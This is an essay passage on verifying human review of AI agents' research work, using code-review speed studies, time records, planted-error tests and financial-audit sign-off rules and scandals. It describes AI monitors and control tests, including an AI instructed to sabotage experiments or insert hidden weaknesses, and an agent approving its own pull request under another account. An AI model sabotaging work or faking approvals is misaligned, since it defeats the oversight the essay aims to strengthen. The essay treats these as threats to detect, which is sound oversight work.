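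Grading also depends on judgement. Two honest raters could disagree about whether a reviewer who skimmed the logs had read the work in full, or whether a new chart is a change of substance. Definitions with worked examples would settle many cases, and the British minister's power to list cases serves roughly that purpose. For the rest, a laboratory could have two people grade the same sample, then publish how often they agreed. It could also publish its AI-led share under strict and lenient readings. The invented laboratory with 1,000 changes would then report a range of 45% to 60%, which would be harder to manipulate than a single number.

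The most serious challenge to requiring human review is that people may not be the best reviewers. Chan and colleagues think automated oversight tools could be more effective or cheaper than people, and Anthropic's classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than its human testers did. If automated tools also review research better, requiring human reading could make research less safe by taking money and time from better checks.

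This is a good argument against using human review as the only measure of safety. Chan and colleagues' defect records could settle how strong it is in practice, since they include how much AI helped with each review. Chan and colleagues also propose experiments that compare teams of people and AI with AI working alone. If the person's job in such a team is mainly to oversee, and the team does better, human oversight is still improving the work. If the team does no better, mandatory human review needs another justification, such as keeping somebody at the laboratory who understands what it is building. An AI reviewer may also miss the same defects as the AI it reviews, and a comparison that counted only the defects found by AI tools would leave those out.

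A laboratory in which one model runs the experiments and another catches the mistakes is more automated than one that relies on tired engineers, though it may also be safer. Its published figures should count the second model's work as AI work, even if an engineer approves the result.

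## Time records and other evidence that a review took place

A laboratory can mark an experiment as "read in full" even if nobody had time to read it. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the hours reviewers had with the amount of work they approved. This requires an estimate of how fast people can read code and still find its faults. Software engineers have collected such estimates since the 1970s.

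### How fast people can read code

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) gave early figures for review speed, based on Fagan's work at IBM. Four people, usually a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester, each studied the code alone and then met while one of them talked through all of it. For operating-system code, Fagan advised planning for 125 lines an hour of private study and 150 lines an hour in the meeting, so each person would cover about 68 lines an hour over the two stages combined. He limited sessions to two hours, with at most two a day, because most teams found fewer errors in longer sessions.

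Reviewers went through business software four to six times faster. At the insurance company Aetna, a team studied one program at 709 statements an hour and inspected it at 539. Inspections of the design and the code together still caught 82% of all errors found, including those found in tests and six months of use. A safe review speed for one kind of code can therefore be several times slower than another kind needs.

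Later studies mostly found that faster reviewers miss more. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reproduces measurements by Russell (1991). The last column here adds a simple multiplication to them.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

The reviewers found about six errors an hour at every speed. Those who worked five times as fast therefore found about a fifth as many errors per line, so unless their code was much cleaner, they missed most of its errors.

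The best-known upper limit on review speed comes from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months, ending in 2006. SmartBear, which sells the review software they used, analysed 2,500 of the reviews. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews*, the company concluded that reviewers should go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and look at no more than 400 lines at once, and that someone who exceeds 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Conley, a developer who blogged about the study, quotes a finding that 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average.

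There are reasons to treat these limits as rough. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each. Even if every review within SmartBear's recommended size had reached the 400-line limit, more than two-thirds of the code would have been in larger reviews, unless the total counts whole files and not just changed lines. Cause and effect may also run both ways. Writing up defects takes time, so finding many of them slows a review, and a reviewer may go faster because the code is simple and clean.

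Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, dealt with part of this problem by allowing for differences in programmers' ability. They analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work, and found that review speed still mattered. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that programmers at one organisation reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour and caught 14% of its defects, while colleagues who inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour caught 68%. Speed can't account for the whole gap, because the colleagues also had the advantage of not having written the code.

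These studies predate coding agents. Research on agents' pull requests has mostly counted comments, rounds of review and time to merge, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such records give little insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human code, which is one hint that AI-written code isn't easier to review. Still, applying the older studies' review speeds to agents' code assumes that it is about as hard to read as human code.

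### An upper bound on what reviewers read

Suppose reviewers spent H hours and approved L lines, and that r is the highest speed, in lines an hour, at which they could still find faults. They can't have read more than H × r lines properly, so:

share of lines read properly ≤ (H × r) / L

If a reviewer spends two hours on 4,000 lines and can usefully read 400 lines an hour, she can have read at most 800 of them properly, or 20%. If this calculation gives more than 100%, she had time to read everything, so the calculation doesn't rule out a full review.

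The answer depends heavily on r. For the same two hours and 4,000 lines:

| Assumed top speed (lines an hour) | Where it comes from | Most she can have read properly |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Fagan's meetings on operating-system code | 7.5% |
| 200 | Kemerer and Paulk | 10% |
| 400 | The lower end of SmartBear's limit | 20% |
| 1,000 | The speed above which SmartBear presumes nobody is looking | 50% |

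An evaluator who suspects nominal review should assume a reading speed that is generous to the laboratory. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer could have read at most half of the 4,000 lines, and the laboratory can hardly answer that its engineers are unusually quick.

The evaluator should also calculate the bound for each change before adding the bounds together. Suppose a reviewer approves two changes of 400 lines each, spending two hours on the first and no time on the second. At 400 lines an hour, two hours is enough to read all 800 lines, but she can have read only the first change, or 50% of the lines. If a laboratory requires two people to read every line, the evaluator also has to halve the bound, because time the second person spends on lines the first has already read covers no new code.

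Some lines need less reading than others. The inspectors in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) averaged about 630 lines an hour, well above the usually recommended rate, and found a reasonable number of defects. The count included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed the inspectors to certain parts of the code, so they read the rest faster. L should similarly exclude automatically generated files. If such files made up half of the 4,000 lines, the bound at 400 lines an hour would rise from 20% to 40%.

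The bound can show that a review was too short, but a reviewer with plenty of time may still have done a poor job. She may have had time to read every line of thirty small changes without judging the experiment they belonged to. Even attentive reviewers may miss the most important faults. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, cites research at Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews there rarely caught deep logic errors and were mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

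### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Time records showed that human review was nominal at the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm flagged tests and treatments that weren't on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did this without opening the patients' files.

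Cigna's 300,000 denials took 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, and a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, whereas an engineer who reads 600 lines of code an hour may just be very good.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that it let doctors reject claims without examining them. If a rule such as "we don't cover this test for this diagnosis" is too mechanical to need a doctor's judgement, as a defender could argue, then the doctor's signature adds nothing to the algorithm's decision and the denial is automated.

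ProPublica's report opens with the case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician who appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. A different Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An outside doctor then read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently considered the records and still made a poor decision, so a longer review would not necessarily have helped.

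Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. Two Cigna members also sued the company in federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they accused it of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, and that their complaint relied on the same 1.2-second average.

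ProPublica got much of its evidence from Cigna's management records. The company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. AI laboratories hold comparable records about their engineers, but an outsider would normally need the laboratory's permission to see them.

### What a laboratory's records can establish

Code review software records when a pull request was opened and when it was approved. The time between the two is the most the reviewer can have spent on it. If an agent opens a 2,000-line change at 2:00 and an engineer approves it at 2:03, then at 400 lines an hour she had time to read about 20 lines, or 1% of the change. Long intervals are much less informative, because a reviewer may spend only ten seconds on a change that waited from Friday evening to Monday morning.

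An evaluator can learn more by looking at all of a reviewer's approvals together. Suppose 12 changes totalling 3,000 lines arrive at 9:00 and one engineer approves them all by 9:30. The time between arrival and approval is up to half an hour for each change, which looks reasonable on its own, but she has only that half hour for all 12, enough to review about 7% of the lines.

Short intervals can also be innocent, because the engineer who ran the agent may have read the code on her own computer before opening the pull request. This matters because she is often the only reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that no one except the developer who invoked the agent examined 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer,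 and less if she doesn't.

Time to merge is an even weaker measure. The same study found that agents' pull requests were merged several times faster than human ones and discussed less. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average, but those from four of the five agents received more comments than human ones. It suggests that agents' changes may be narrower and so easier to assess. A fast merge could therefore mean that the change was small, that the reviewer was efficient or that nobody reviewed it.

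Comments are better evidence, although their number and length can mislead. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) uses median comment length to approximate the depth of feedback, so a long complaint about formatting would count for more than "this test can't fail". Reading the comments is slower but more reliable. At Cisco, about 15% of authors annotated their code for reviewers in advance, and reviewers found barely any defects in the annotated code. The authors might have already fixed the defects, or the reviewers might have only checked that the code matched the notes. To find out which, the company SmartBear read a random sample of 300 of these reviews. It favoured the first explanation because in many of them reviewers disputed the notes or looked at other parts of the code.

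The same doubt applies more strongly to coding agents, which usually describe their own changes in the pull request. An author at Cisco had to retrace her reasoning to write her notes, and might catch a mistake while doing so. An agent may produce a fluent description of faulty code without detecting the fault, and a reviewer who only compares the description with the code will find that they agree.

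Changes made after a review are good evidence that it had some effect, provided that a person asked for them. An agent may revise its code in response to an automated reviewer, or because a test failed, and the log will show a new version in either case. A test that the reviewer wrote, or an experiment she reran with different settings, is evidence that she examined the work, but a passing test is usually evidence only about the code, because most teams' tests start automatically when a pull request opens.

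### Measuring researchers' hours

The formula also works for a whole laboratory if someone can estimate H. Chan and colleagues propose measuring how AI researchers divide their time. Software would track what was on each researcher's screen, possibly using AI to sort it into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI assistants and reviewing AI's output. The company would then report the median and mean share of time for each category.

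Suppose a laboratory has 200 engineers who merge 5 million lines in a month of 20 working days. Without time records, an evaluator could still apply Fagan's maximum of four hours of review a day. That allows 16,000 hours, enough to cover 6.4 million lines at 400 an hour, so the maximum cannot rule out that every line was properly read. If the time metric shows that engineers spent 10% of a 160-hour month reviewing AI's output, the laboratory had 3,200 review hours, enough for 1.28 million lines. At most 26% of the merged lines can then have been properly read. The true share is probably lower, because some of those hours would have gone on charts and summaries.

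A trend over several months would be useful even without a line count. If the amount of merged code doubles while review hours stay flat, the laboratory has either cut the review time per line or begun to skip reviews. Chan and colleagues caution that time allocation can also shift because a company's priorities changed, and that figures for people of different skill working on different problems are hard to combine. They think outside organisations could build the tracking software, which might make results from several laboratories easier to compare.

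People have very few working hours compared with the amount of work agents do. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, Soni reported for Reuters that an automated monitor screened every action of Anthropic's agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000 of their billion-plus decisions, or more than 21,000. If people had spent even Cigna's 1.2 seconds on each decision, they would have needed about 333,000 hours, a month's full-time work for more than 2,000 people.

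Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts each week. These go through further automated review, and Mint reports that only about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. Reading all the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours a week, the work of more than 400 full-time employees. Given the flag rate that Business Today reports, about one transcript in every one to two million reaches a person by this route.

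These 50 cases don't measure all human review at Anthropic, because the monitoring looks for harmful or unauthorised behaviour rather than weak experiments, and engineers also see what their own agents produce. The monitoring may work well for finding the most dangerous cases, since the automated stages can sort transcripts far faster than people could. But a company that described its agents' work as "monitored, with human review" on this basis could badly mislead readers about how much people had read, even though the description of the process would be accurate.

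### How time records go wrong

Time records can overstate or understate how long a reviewer spent reading. If she leaves a pull request open while she eats lunch, the upper bound comes out too high but is still valid. If she prints the code and reads it on a train, the software misses that time, and the bound can wrongly show that she skipped most of the work.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that screen tracking misses thinking done away from the office, and that a researcher may put more mental effort into a short review than into a long one. In research, off-screen thinking can be the most valuable part of a review. An engineer may realise on the way home that a comparison is unfair, and a time log would not record that thinking. This limitation matters less when the review involves reading thousands of lines of code, which few people can do without the code in front of them.

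A stronger objection to any fixed speed limit is that reviewers differ in expertise. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts research by Porter and colleagues, who found that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects a review would find, and that changing the procedure made a negligible difference. An expert who wrote the original module may find a defect in five minutes that a newcomer would miss in an hour. Kemerer and Paulk's result suggests that speed matters for able people too, but it doesn't establish the same limit for everyone. If an expert seems to have reviewed too fast, an evaluator can ask her to explain a few changes she approved, which would be fairer than assuming she didn't read them.

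Software that monitors reviewers' screens all day would intrude on their privacy, which Chan and colleagues list among the problems to solve before anyone introduces their metric. A laboratory could reduce the intrusion by recording only the time a change is open in the review tool, deleting individual records after a short period and sharing only team totals with outsiders. These totals would be enough to calculate an overall bound, but they would hide one exhausted reviewer among twenty careful ones.

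Privacy rules would also make the records harder to misuse in performance reviews, which matters because time spent is easy to fake. If a laboratory required at least 30 minutes on every change, engineers would soon learn to open the page and do something else, and the log would look good but contain almost no information. An engineer might also waste half an hour on a trivial change to satisfy the rule, leaving less time for a dangerous one. Cigna's scorecards measured speed, which presumably encouraged reviewers to rush instead. A laboratory would do better to set no targets for review time and let an evaluator examine it in a random sample of past reviews.

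### Planted errors

A planted-error test measures whether a reviewer notices a mistake rather than how long she spent looking. Someone puts an error into a piece of work, sends it for review in the ordinary way, and records whether the reviewer catches it. In one such test, Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, only 13.6% of the testers refused a planted dangerous command.

Researchers have long studied code review by planting defects in the code. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), teams of one to four reviewers, some with a checklist and some without, looked for planted defects. The experiment measured the share of these defects each team found, the minutes it took, and the number of false alarms. Any workplace test of this kind needs to count false alarms too, because a reviewer who objected to every change would catch all the planted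 errors without telling good changes from bad.

Planting errors also lets a laboratory estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 40 errors in a month and reviewers catch 12 (30%), along with 9 real errors in the same changes. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the changes contained about 30 real errors, and reviewers missed about 21. The laboratory could use this estimate to decide which work is safe to review lightly, without waiting for errors to cause damage.

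A reviewer who normally catches half of such errors has about a 3% chance of missing five in a row, so one reviewer's five misses are worrying but not conclusive. The chance of missing ten in a row is about 0.1%.

Planted errors and time records can be used to check each other. If the time records and an assumed reading speed imply that reviewers read at most 20% of the lines, they should catch no more than about 20% of the errors a laboratory plants at random. If they catch 60%, either the assumed reading speed was too low or the reviewers know where errors tend to occur and look there first. An expert whose time records look suspicious could use this test to show that she did review the work.

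For AI research, Chan and colleagues propose a more ambitious test, in which a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate test results, then report what percentage of these attempts its oversight caught. They recommend running the tests in an isolated copy of the company's research environment to prevent real harm, and accept that this makes the tests less realistic. The percentage would cover the whole oversight system, so it could be 95% even if an automated monitor made every catch and people made none. To measure human review, the company would need to report separately how people did on the attempts that the automated tools missed.

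Planting ordinary errors in daily work would be more realistic, but it needs a safeguard, such as an automatic block on merging any change that contains one. Staff should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. They may then read more carefully, which is no problem if the tests are permanent, but would make review look better than it usually is at a laboratory that ran them only for the month before an evaluation. The tests should also be rare. If one change in ten contains a planted error and one in a thousand contains a serious real one, reviewers will learn to expect errors and look harder than they would if they saw only the real ones.

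The planted errors also need to match the kind of review the laboratory claims to do. A reversed comparison in one line tests whether somebody read that line. To test whether anyone judged the research, the evaluator could plant a flawed experiment, such as one whose data filter removes the hardest problems from the test set. Such a flaw takes more skill to design, and reviewers may disagree about whether it is a flaw, so the laboratory would need to decide beforehand what counts as catching it.

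## Sign-off rules in financial auditing

A laboratory that wanted outsiders to trust its review records could borrow rules from financial auditing. Auditors of American public companies work under standards that set out who signs for which work, what a signer must have examined, and what the files must show. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, writes the standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, must approve them. Auditors have still signed for a good deal of work that nobody did, so their failures are worth studying too.

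### Who signs for what

In an audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's financial statements give a fair picture of its finances. Suppose a junior auditor picks 50 invoices, compares each with the bank records and writes up the result. She signs and dates the write-up, which is one of many working papers in the audit's files. A senior colleague or manager reads it and signs as reviewer. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, reviews the most important papers and decides whether the firm can sign its report. A second partner from outside the team then reviews the main judgements, and the firm can't release the report until that partner agrees.

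Supervision under the PCAOB's *AS 1201* starts before the testing. The partner, or a colleague who helps her supervise, should tell team members the purpose of their tests and when, how and how extensively to do them. Afterwards, the reviewer should evaluate whether the staff did and documented the work, whether the work met its objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. In the earlier example of an agent's project split into thirty pull requests, no reviewer checked whether the results supported the conclusion.

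The partner can delegate review, but this doesn't reduce her responsibility. She must personally read enough of the files to determine that the team followed its plan, made appropriate judgements on significant questions and gathered enough evidence for the report. The amount of supervision depends on the risk of a serious error, the kind of work and the skill of the person doing it, so the standard allows light review of an experienced colleague's routine tests.

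### What the files must show

The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires audit files to "clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed" and to identify who performed it, who reviewed it, and the date of the review. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit should be able to work out from the files what the team did, found and concluded.

Some of the more detailed rules would be valuable in a research laboratory. The junior auditor has to identify the invoices she tested, for example by their numbers or by the rule she used to select them, so someone else could look at the same ones. The team must keep information that contradicts its final conclusion. An equivalent rule for agents would keep their failed attempts in the file with the one that seemed to work. If doubts arise later about whether the team did a test, an oral explanation alone doesn't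 count as persuasive evidence under the standard.

The reviews must be complete before the firm releases its report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file, and after that nobody may delete anything. People may add material, but they have to record the date, their name and the reason.

A partner's approval doesn't change the record of who did the work. A junior auditor remains the preparer of her working paper even if three people approve it, and a reviewer who asks for a correction is still a reviewer. A laboratory could apply the same rule by recording the AI agent as preparer and the engineer as reviewer. Human approval could then indicate how well people had checked the agent's work without reclassifying it as human work.

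### The second partner

The second partner carries out what the PCAOB calls an engagement quality review. *AS 1220* requires him to know enough to lead the audit himself. He must be independent of the client and, unless his firm is exempt, can't have led either of the previous two audits. He shouldn't make decisions for the team, since he would then be reviewing his own choices.

The reviewer examines the most important judgements rather than redoing the audit. These include how the team planned the work, which risks it considered significant, and how it dealt with the errors it found. The reviewer talks to the partner, reads the related files, and may approve the report only if he isn't aware of a significant deficiency, such as missing evidence or a wrong conclusion. A reviewer who read nothing could meet that condition, so the standard also requires him to have done the review with due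 care. The files must identify the documents he reviewed and the date he approved the report.

I think this is the most useful idea for a laboratory to borrow. In the thirty-piece project, one outside reviewer could have spent two hours on only the agent's hypothesis and its test. The reviewer would have needed the authority to stop the team from acting on the result, and a file that included the plan and the abandoned runs as well as the code.

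The reviewer must be independent of the client but can be a partner in the same firm, and may not want to hold up a colleague's report. A laboratory's reviewer would have the same difficulty.

### How much a firm must do before it can lead

A firm often can't audit a multinational company alone, so it uses other firms abroad. The PCAOB had to decide how little of the work a firm can do and still sign as the lead auditor. Under its *AS 2101*, the engagement partner has to determine whether her firm's participation is sufficient, considering three factors together. The last column applies these factors to the agent's thirty-piece project.

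| Factor | In an audit | In the agent's project |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the firm's own part | Which offices or subsidiaries it audited, and how much they matter to the whole company | People made the request, and the agent did nearly everything else |
| Risk in that part | Whether it covered the places where a serious error is most likely, or left them to others | The agent made the riskiest choice, which data to test on |
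| Supervision | How closely it supervised the other firms | People read each piece of code, but nobody reviewed the plan |

On these factors, people did too little to count as leading the project. Reading all thirty pieces counts as some supervision, but AS 1201 calls for more when one firm supervises another. The lead auditor should explain the scope and the main risks in writing, get a written description of the tests the other firm plans, and decide whether to change them. An engineer who had approved the agent's plan in advance and replaced its test set would have had a much better claim to having led the project.

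When firms divide responsibility for an audit, the lead firm's report refers to the other firms' work instead of taking responsibility for it. Under the standard, a firm's participation is ordinarily not sufficient for it to serve as lead if the firms it refers to together audit more than 50% of the company's assets or revenues. A firm that left 40% of the assets and 55% of the revenues to such firms would therefore ordinarily not qualify.

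The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, and the three factors allow many more. The partner who makes the decision also wants to keep the client, although the second partner has to evaluate her conclusion. A laboratory would have a similar conflict of interest when deciding whether its own people had done enough to call a project human-led. It could reduce the conflict by having someone outside the project decide, and by setting a limit on the agent's share of the important choices.

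### Counting audit hours

Investors can look up which firms shared an audit. For each public-company audit, the lead firm files a short document called Form AP, in which it names the engagement partner. It also calculates each other firm's share of total audit hours and, according to PCAOB guidance, names every firm with a share of 5% or more. For example, if a Brazilian firm works 5,200 hours of a 20,000-hour audit and a Danish firm works 800, the lead firm names the Brazilian firm and reports its share as 26%, or as a range that includes 26%. The Danish firm's share is 4%, which is below the threshold for being named.

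Form AP attributes those 5,200 hours to the Brazilian firm even if the lead firm planned its tests, reviewed its files and took full responsibility for its work. Supervision helps a firm qualify as lead auditor, but it doesn't change whose hours they were. A laboratory could likewise publish who supervised a project alongside who did how much of the work.

Hours are a poor measure of an agent's share of the work. If engineers spend 60 hours on a project and an agent runs for 40, the AI share is 40%. If a faster model does the agent's part in 10 hours, the share drops to 14% even though the AI did the same work. Running ten agents in parallel would raise the share. Hours are still a good way to compare people with each other, for example to see how much of the human time went to review.

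The PCAOB reports that its staff still find many errors in the forms audit firms file, including wrong percentages and wrong answers about whether a firm reached 5%. Audit firms work with figures professionally and report under a fixed definition, so a laboratory's first figures would probably be less accurate.

### Signing for work that nobody did

Auditors use the term "premature sign-off" for signing for a step without having finished it. An SEC order on Deloitte's Chinese firm describes a very similar practice, in which staff recorded that they had checked the supporting evidence for certain items, although the files didn't show that they had. Partners also failed to supervise them properly. Deloitte-China's own investigation found these failings in at least nine audits of parts of larger companies.

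Firms also sign whole reports too early. According to an SEC notice, the PCAOB found that in about 40% of the public-company audits it inspected in 2022, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion, up from about 34% in 2021 and 29% in 2020. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit can also reach the right conclusion. But many firms signed too early despite having standards, a second partner and a reasonable expectation of inspection.

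The worst recent case is BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm with many clients. In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. On the owner's instructions, staff had copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates, and presented them as new work. The files recorded planning meetings that never took place, and reviews by Borgers and a second partner that neither had done.

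BF Borgers's audit software recorded separate approvals by a staff auditor, the engagement partner and the quality reviewer. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* explains that Borgers gave the usernames for all three to one member of staff, who signed for each of them within seconds. Borgers and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid a combined $14 million and accepted a permanent ban on practising as accountants before the SEC.

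An AI laboratory could create the same kind of false record by accident. An agent working with an engineer's login could open a pull request under one account and approve it under another, and the log would show two people. The three Borgers approvals would look normal to anyone who checked only that each box had a name in it, but they were made seconds apart, which revealed the problem. A laboratory could look for similarly rapid approvals, but it would do better to require the reviewer to confirm each one with something the agent can't use, such as a physical security key.

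The firm's workload was another warning. Hamilton & Associates Law Group quotes a PCAOB inspection report in which one Borgers partner was responsible for 147 public-company audits in a year, one quality reviewer for 103, and another for 74. If they had each worked 2,000 hours and done nothing else, the partner would have had less than 14 hours for each audit and the busier reviewer about 19. Other firms had similar problems. According to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting*, one partner at Marcum oversaw 75 public companies, and a quality reviewer there had 118.

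Long before the SEC acted, the PCAOB found deficiencies in nearly all the Borgers audits it inspected: all seven covered by a 2017 report, eight of nine in 2019, all 10 in 2021 and all 11 in 2022, or 36 of 37 in total. The firm still grew from 80 public-company clients in 2019 to 168 at the start of the 2021 inspection, and it continued to sign audits until 2024.

BF Borgers's clients were much less able to find out. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers with Massive Fraud* (2024) points out that the SEC's evidence about meetings, copied papers and sign-off times came from internal files that clients would not ordinarily see. Anyone reading a laboratory's statement that "a person reviewed every experiment" would know as little about that review as the clients knew about their audits.

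### Changing the clock

Auditors at Deloitte's Canadian firm recorded false dates for their sign-offs, though the reviews themselves may have been real. Until November 2016, the firm's software let auditors choose the date of their own sign-offs. An update then inserted the date automatically from the auditor's computer, but auditors could still alter it by changing the computer's clock. In its order against the firm, the Canadian Public Accountability Board, Canada's audit regulator, found that head-office staff knew about this workaround (CPAB, 2021). They considered telling auditors not to use it, but decided against it because they believed at the time that they couldn't systematically prevent or detect such changes.

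Auditors began changing their clocks soon afterwards. Often, someone would run a program that Deloitte had written to find missing or inconsistent sign-offs, such as a reviewer's signature dated earlier than the preparer's, and then ask colleagues, including partners, to add the signatures and backdate them. Some people also deleted sign-offs and replaced them to correct the sequence, according to the PCAOB's order, quoted in Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers*.

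A review dated before the work it covers could mean that the preparer forgot to sign until later, or that the reviewer approved an unfinished paper. The program found the cases that someone should have looked into, but staff removed the discrepancies instead, which made the files more complete but less accurate. A laboratory that blocked a merge until every review field had an entry would risk the same result. It would do better to let people enter "reviewed late" or "not reviewed" without explaining it to a manager each time.

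The backdating ended after one auditor raised it with senior staff in February 2018. Within weeks, Deloitte had stopped staff from changing the date on their computers. The Canadian regulator counted 29 clients with backdated papers. CPA Ontario (2023), the province's accounting body, later counted more than 930 papers in at least 39 audits, and Deloitte admitted breaches of its code and paid C$1.59 million. Students, managers, engagement partners and quality reviewers all took part, according to the settlement quoted in Going Concern's *Deloitte Auditors Got Caught Changing Their Computer Clocks to Backdate Workpapers*.

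Git has a similar weakness, because it normally takes a commit's date from the engineer's computer. A shared code-review platform records the time of an approval from its own server's clock, which an engineer can't adjust. An evaluator should therefore rely on the server's times and treat commit dates as unverified.

### The rule on partner and manager hours

A signature reveals little about the work behind it, so the PCAOB tried to make audit firms publish more. In November 2024 it adopted a rule requiring firms that audit larger listed companies to report figures on their audits and staff. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm Reporting Standards* lists eight areas, beginning with partner and manager involvement, workload, and training.

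The argument for the rule was that investors and the directors who hire auditors can't see how an audit was done or compare one with another. The PCAOB (2024) expected the figures to give them "additional information, context, and perspective". Large firms already published reports on audit quality, but the Center for Audit Quality (2024), which represents audit firms, acknowledged that the proposal would standardise that information and require public figures on individual audits for the first time.

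Auditors objected mainly to the cost and its side effects. The Center for Audit Quality quoted a Board member who had cautiously supported the proposal but worried that collecting one proposed figure, the hours senior people spend on the riskiest parts of an audit, could distract the team from auditing. The American Institute of CPAs warned that the requirements could drive small and medium-sized firms out of public-company audits, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025).

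The objection about distraction is stronger for some figures than for others. Firms already have to add up audit hours for Form AP when they share an audit, so a total for partners and managers should take little extra work. Splitting those hours by risk would require people to label their time as they worked, and they would often guess. The point about small firms also seems fair, since the cost of a reporting system doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of clients.

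The figures might also have been hard to interpret, since a high share of partner hours could come from careful supervision or from an audit in trouble. Bloomberg Law mentions a partner at another firm, Withum, who worked about 100 hours a week for two consecutive weeks. Those hours would have raised the firm's figure for partner involvement while the partner's judgement was presumably getting worse. That is a good reason to publish workload next to involvement, as the rule would have required, and a laboratory that published its review hours should do the same.

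The rule needed the SEC's approval and never got it. The PCAOB withdrew it on 11 February 2025 after discussions with the SEC, which had changed direction under President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025). The rule stayed on the Board's agenda at the time, but Ho (2025), in *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*, thought it was unclear whether a revised version would appear in the following four years.

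The sign-off rules have become somewhat stricter. Firms used to have 45 days to assemble the final audit file (Federal Register, 2024). The largest firms now have 14 days. The same limit applies to other firms for fiscal years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so many of their first audits under it will finish in early 2027. The PCAOB postponed further amendments to its standards on documentation, planning and quality review, along with a new standard on firms' quality control. The amendments take effect on 15 December 2026. Form AP remains in force, and inspections continue. A May report covers 29 audits by BDO (PCAOB, 2026).

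### What a laboratory could use

The record-keeping rules carry over to an AI laboratory almost unchanged. A laboratory could name the preparer and reviewer of each experiment, take the dates of their work from a server, keep the results that contradict the conclusion, and finish its reviews before it acts on the result. An agent can do most of the clerical work, so the rules would take less effort for a laboratory than for an audit firm. Full files for every merged change would be excessive, because a laboratory may merge thousands of changes a month, whereas an audit firm assembles one file a year for each client's audit. It would make sense to keep full files for training runs and major experiments and lighter ones for the rest.

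Laboratories would find it harder to copy what makes auditors' signatures meaningful. A reviewer can compare an audit with established standards for sufficient evidence, and two experienced auditors will often agree that a test is missing. Researchers have no comparable standards for what makes an experiment sufficient, and they may have good reason to change the plan halfway through. Laboratories could start by setting standards for their more regular work, such as changing production systems or launching training runs.

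Accountants also need a licence, and a regulator can stop them from practising. Borgers can't sign audits for the SEC's purposes at another firm. An engineer who approves experiments without reading them may lose her job, but no outside body can stop her from doing the same at another laboratory. I doubt that licensing researchers would be worthwhile, because the skills change so quickly, but a company could keep its own list of people whose approval counts for a given kind of work.

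Inspection is the part I would most want to copy. The PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect and reads the files, whether or not the firm agrees. The evaluators Anthropic plans to embed would do something similar, but at the company's invitation. The Borgers case suggests they would also need someone able to act on their findings, since seven years passed between the first terrible inspection report and the ban.

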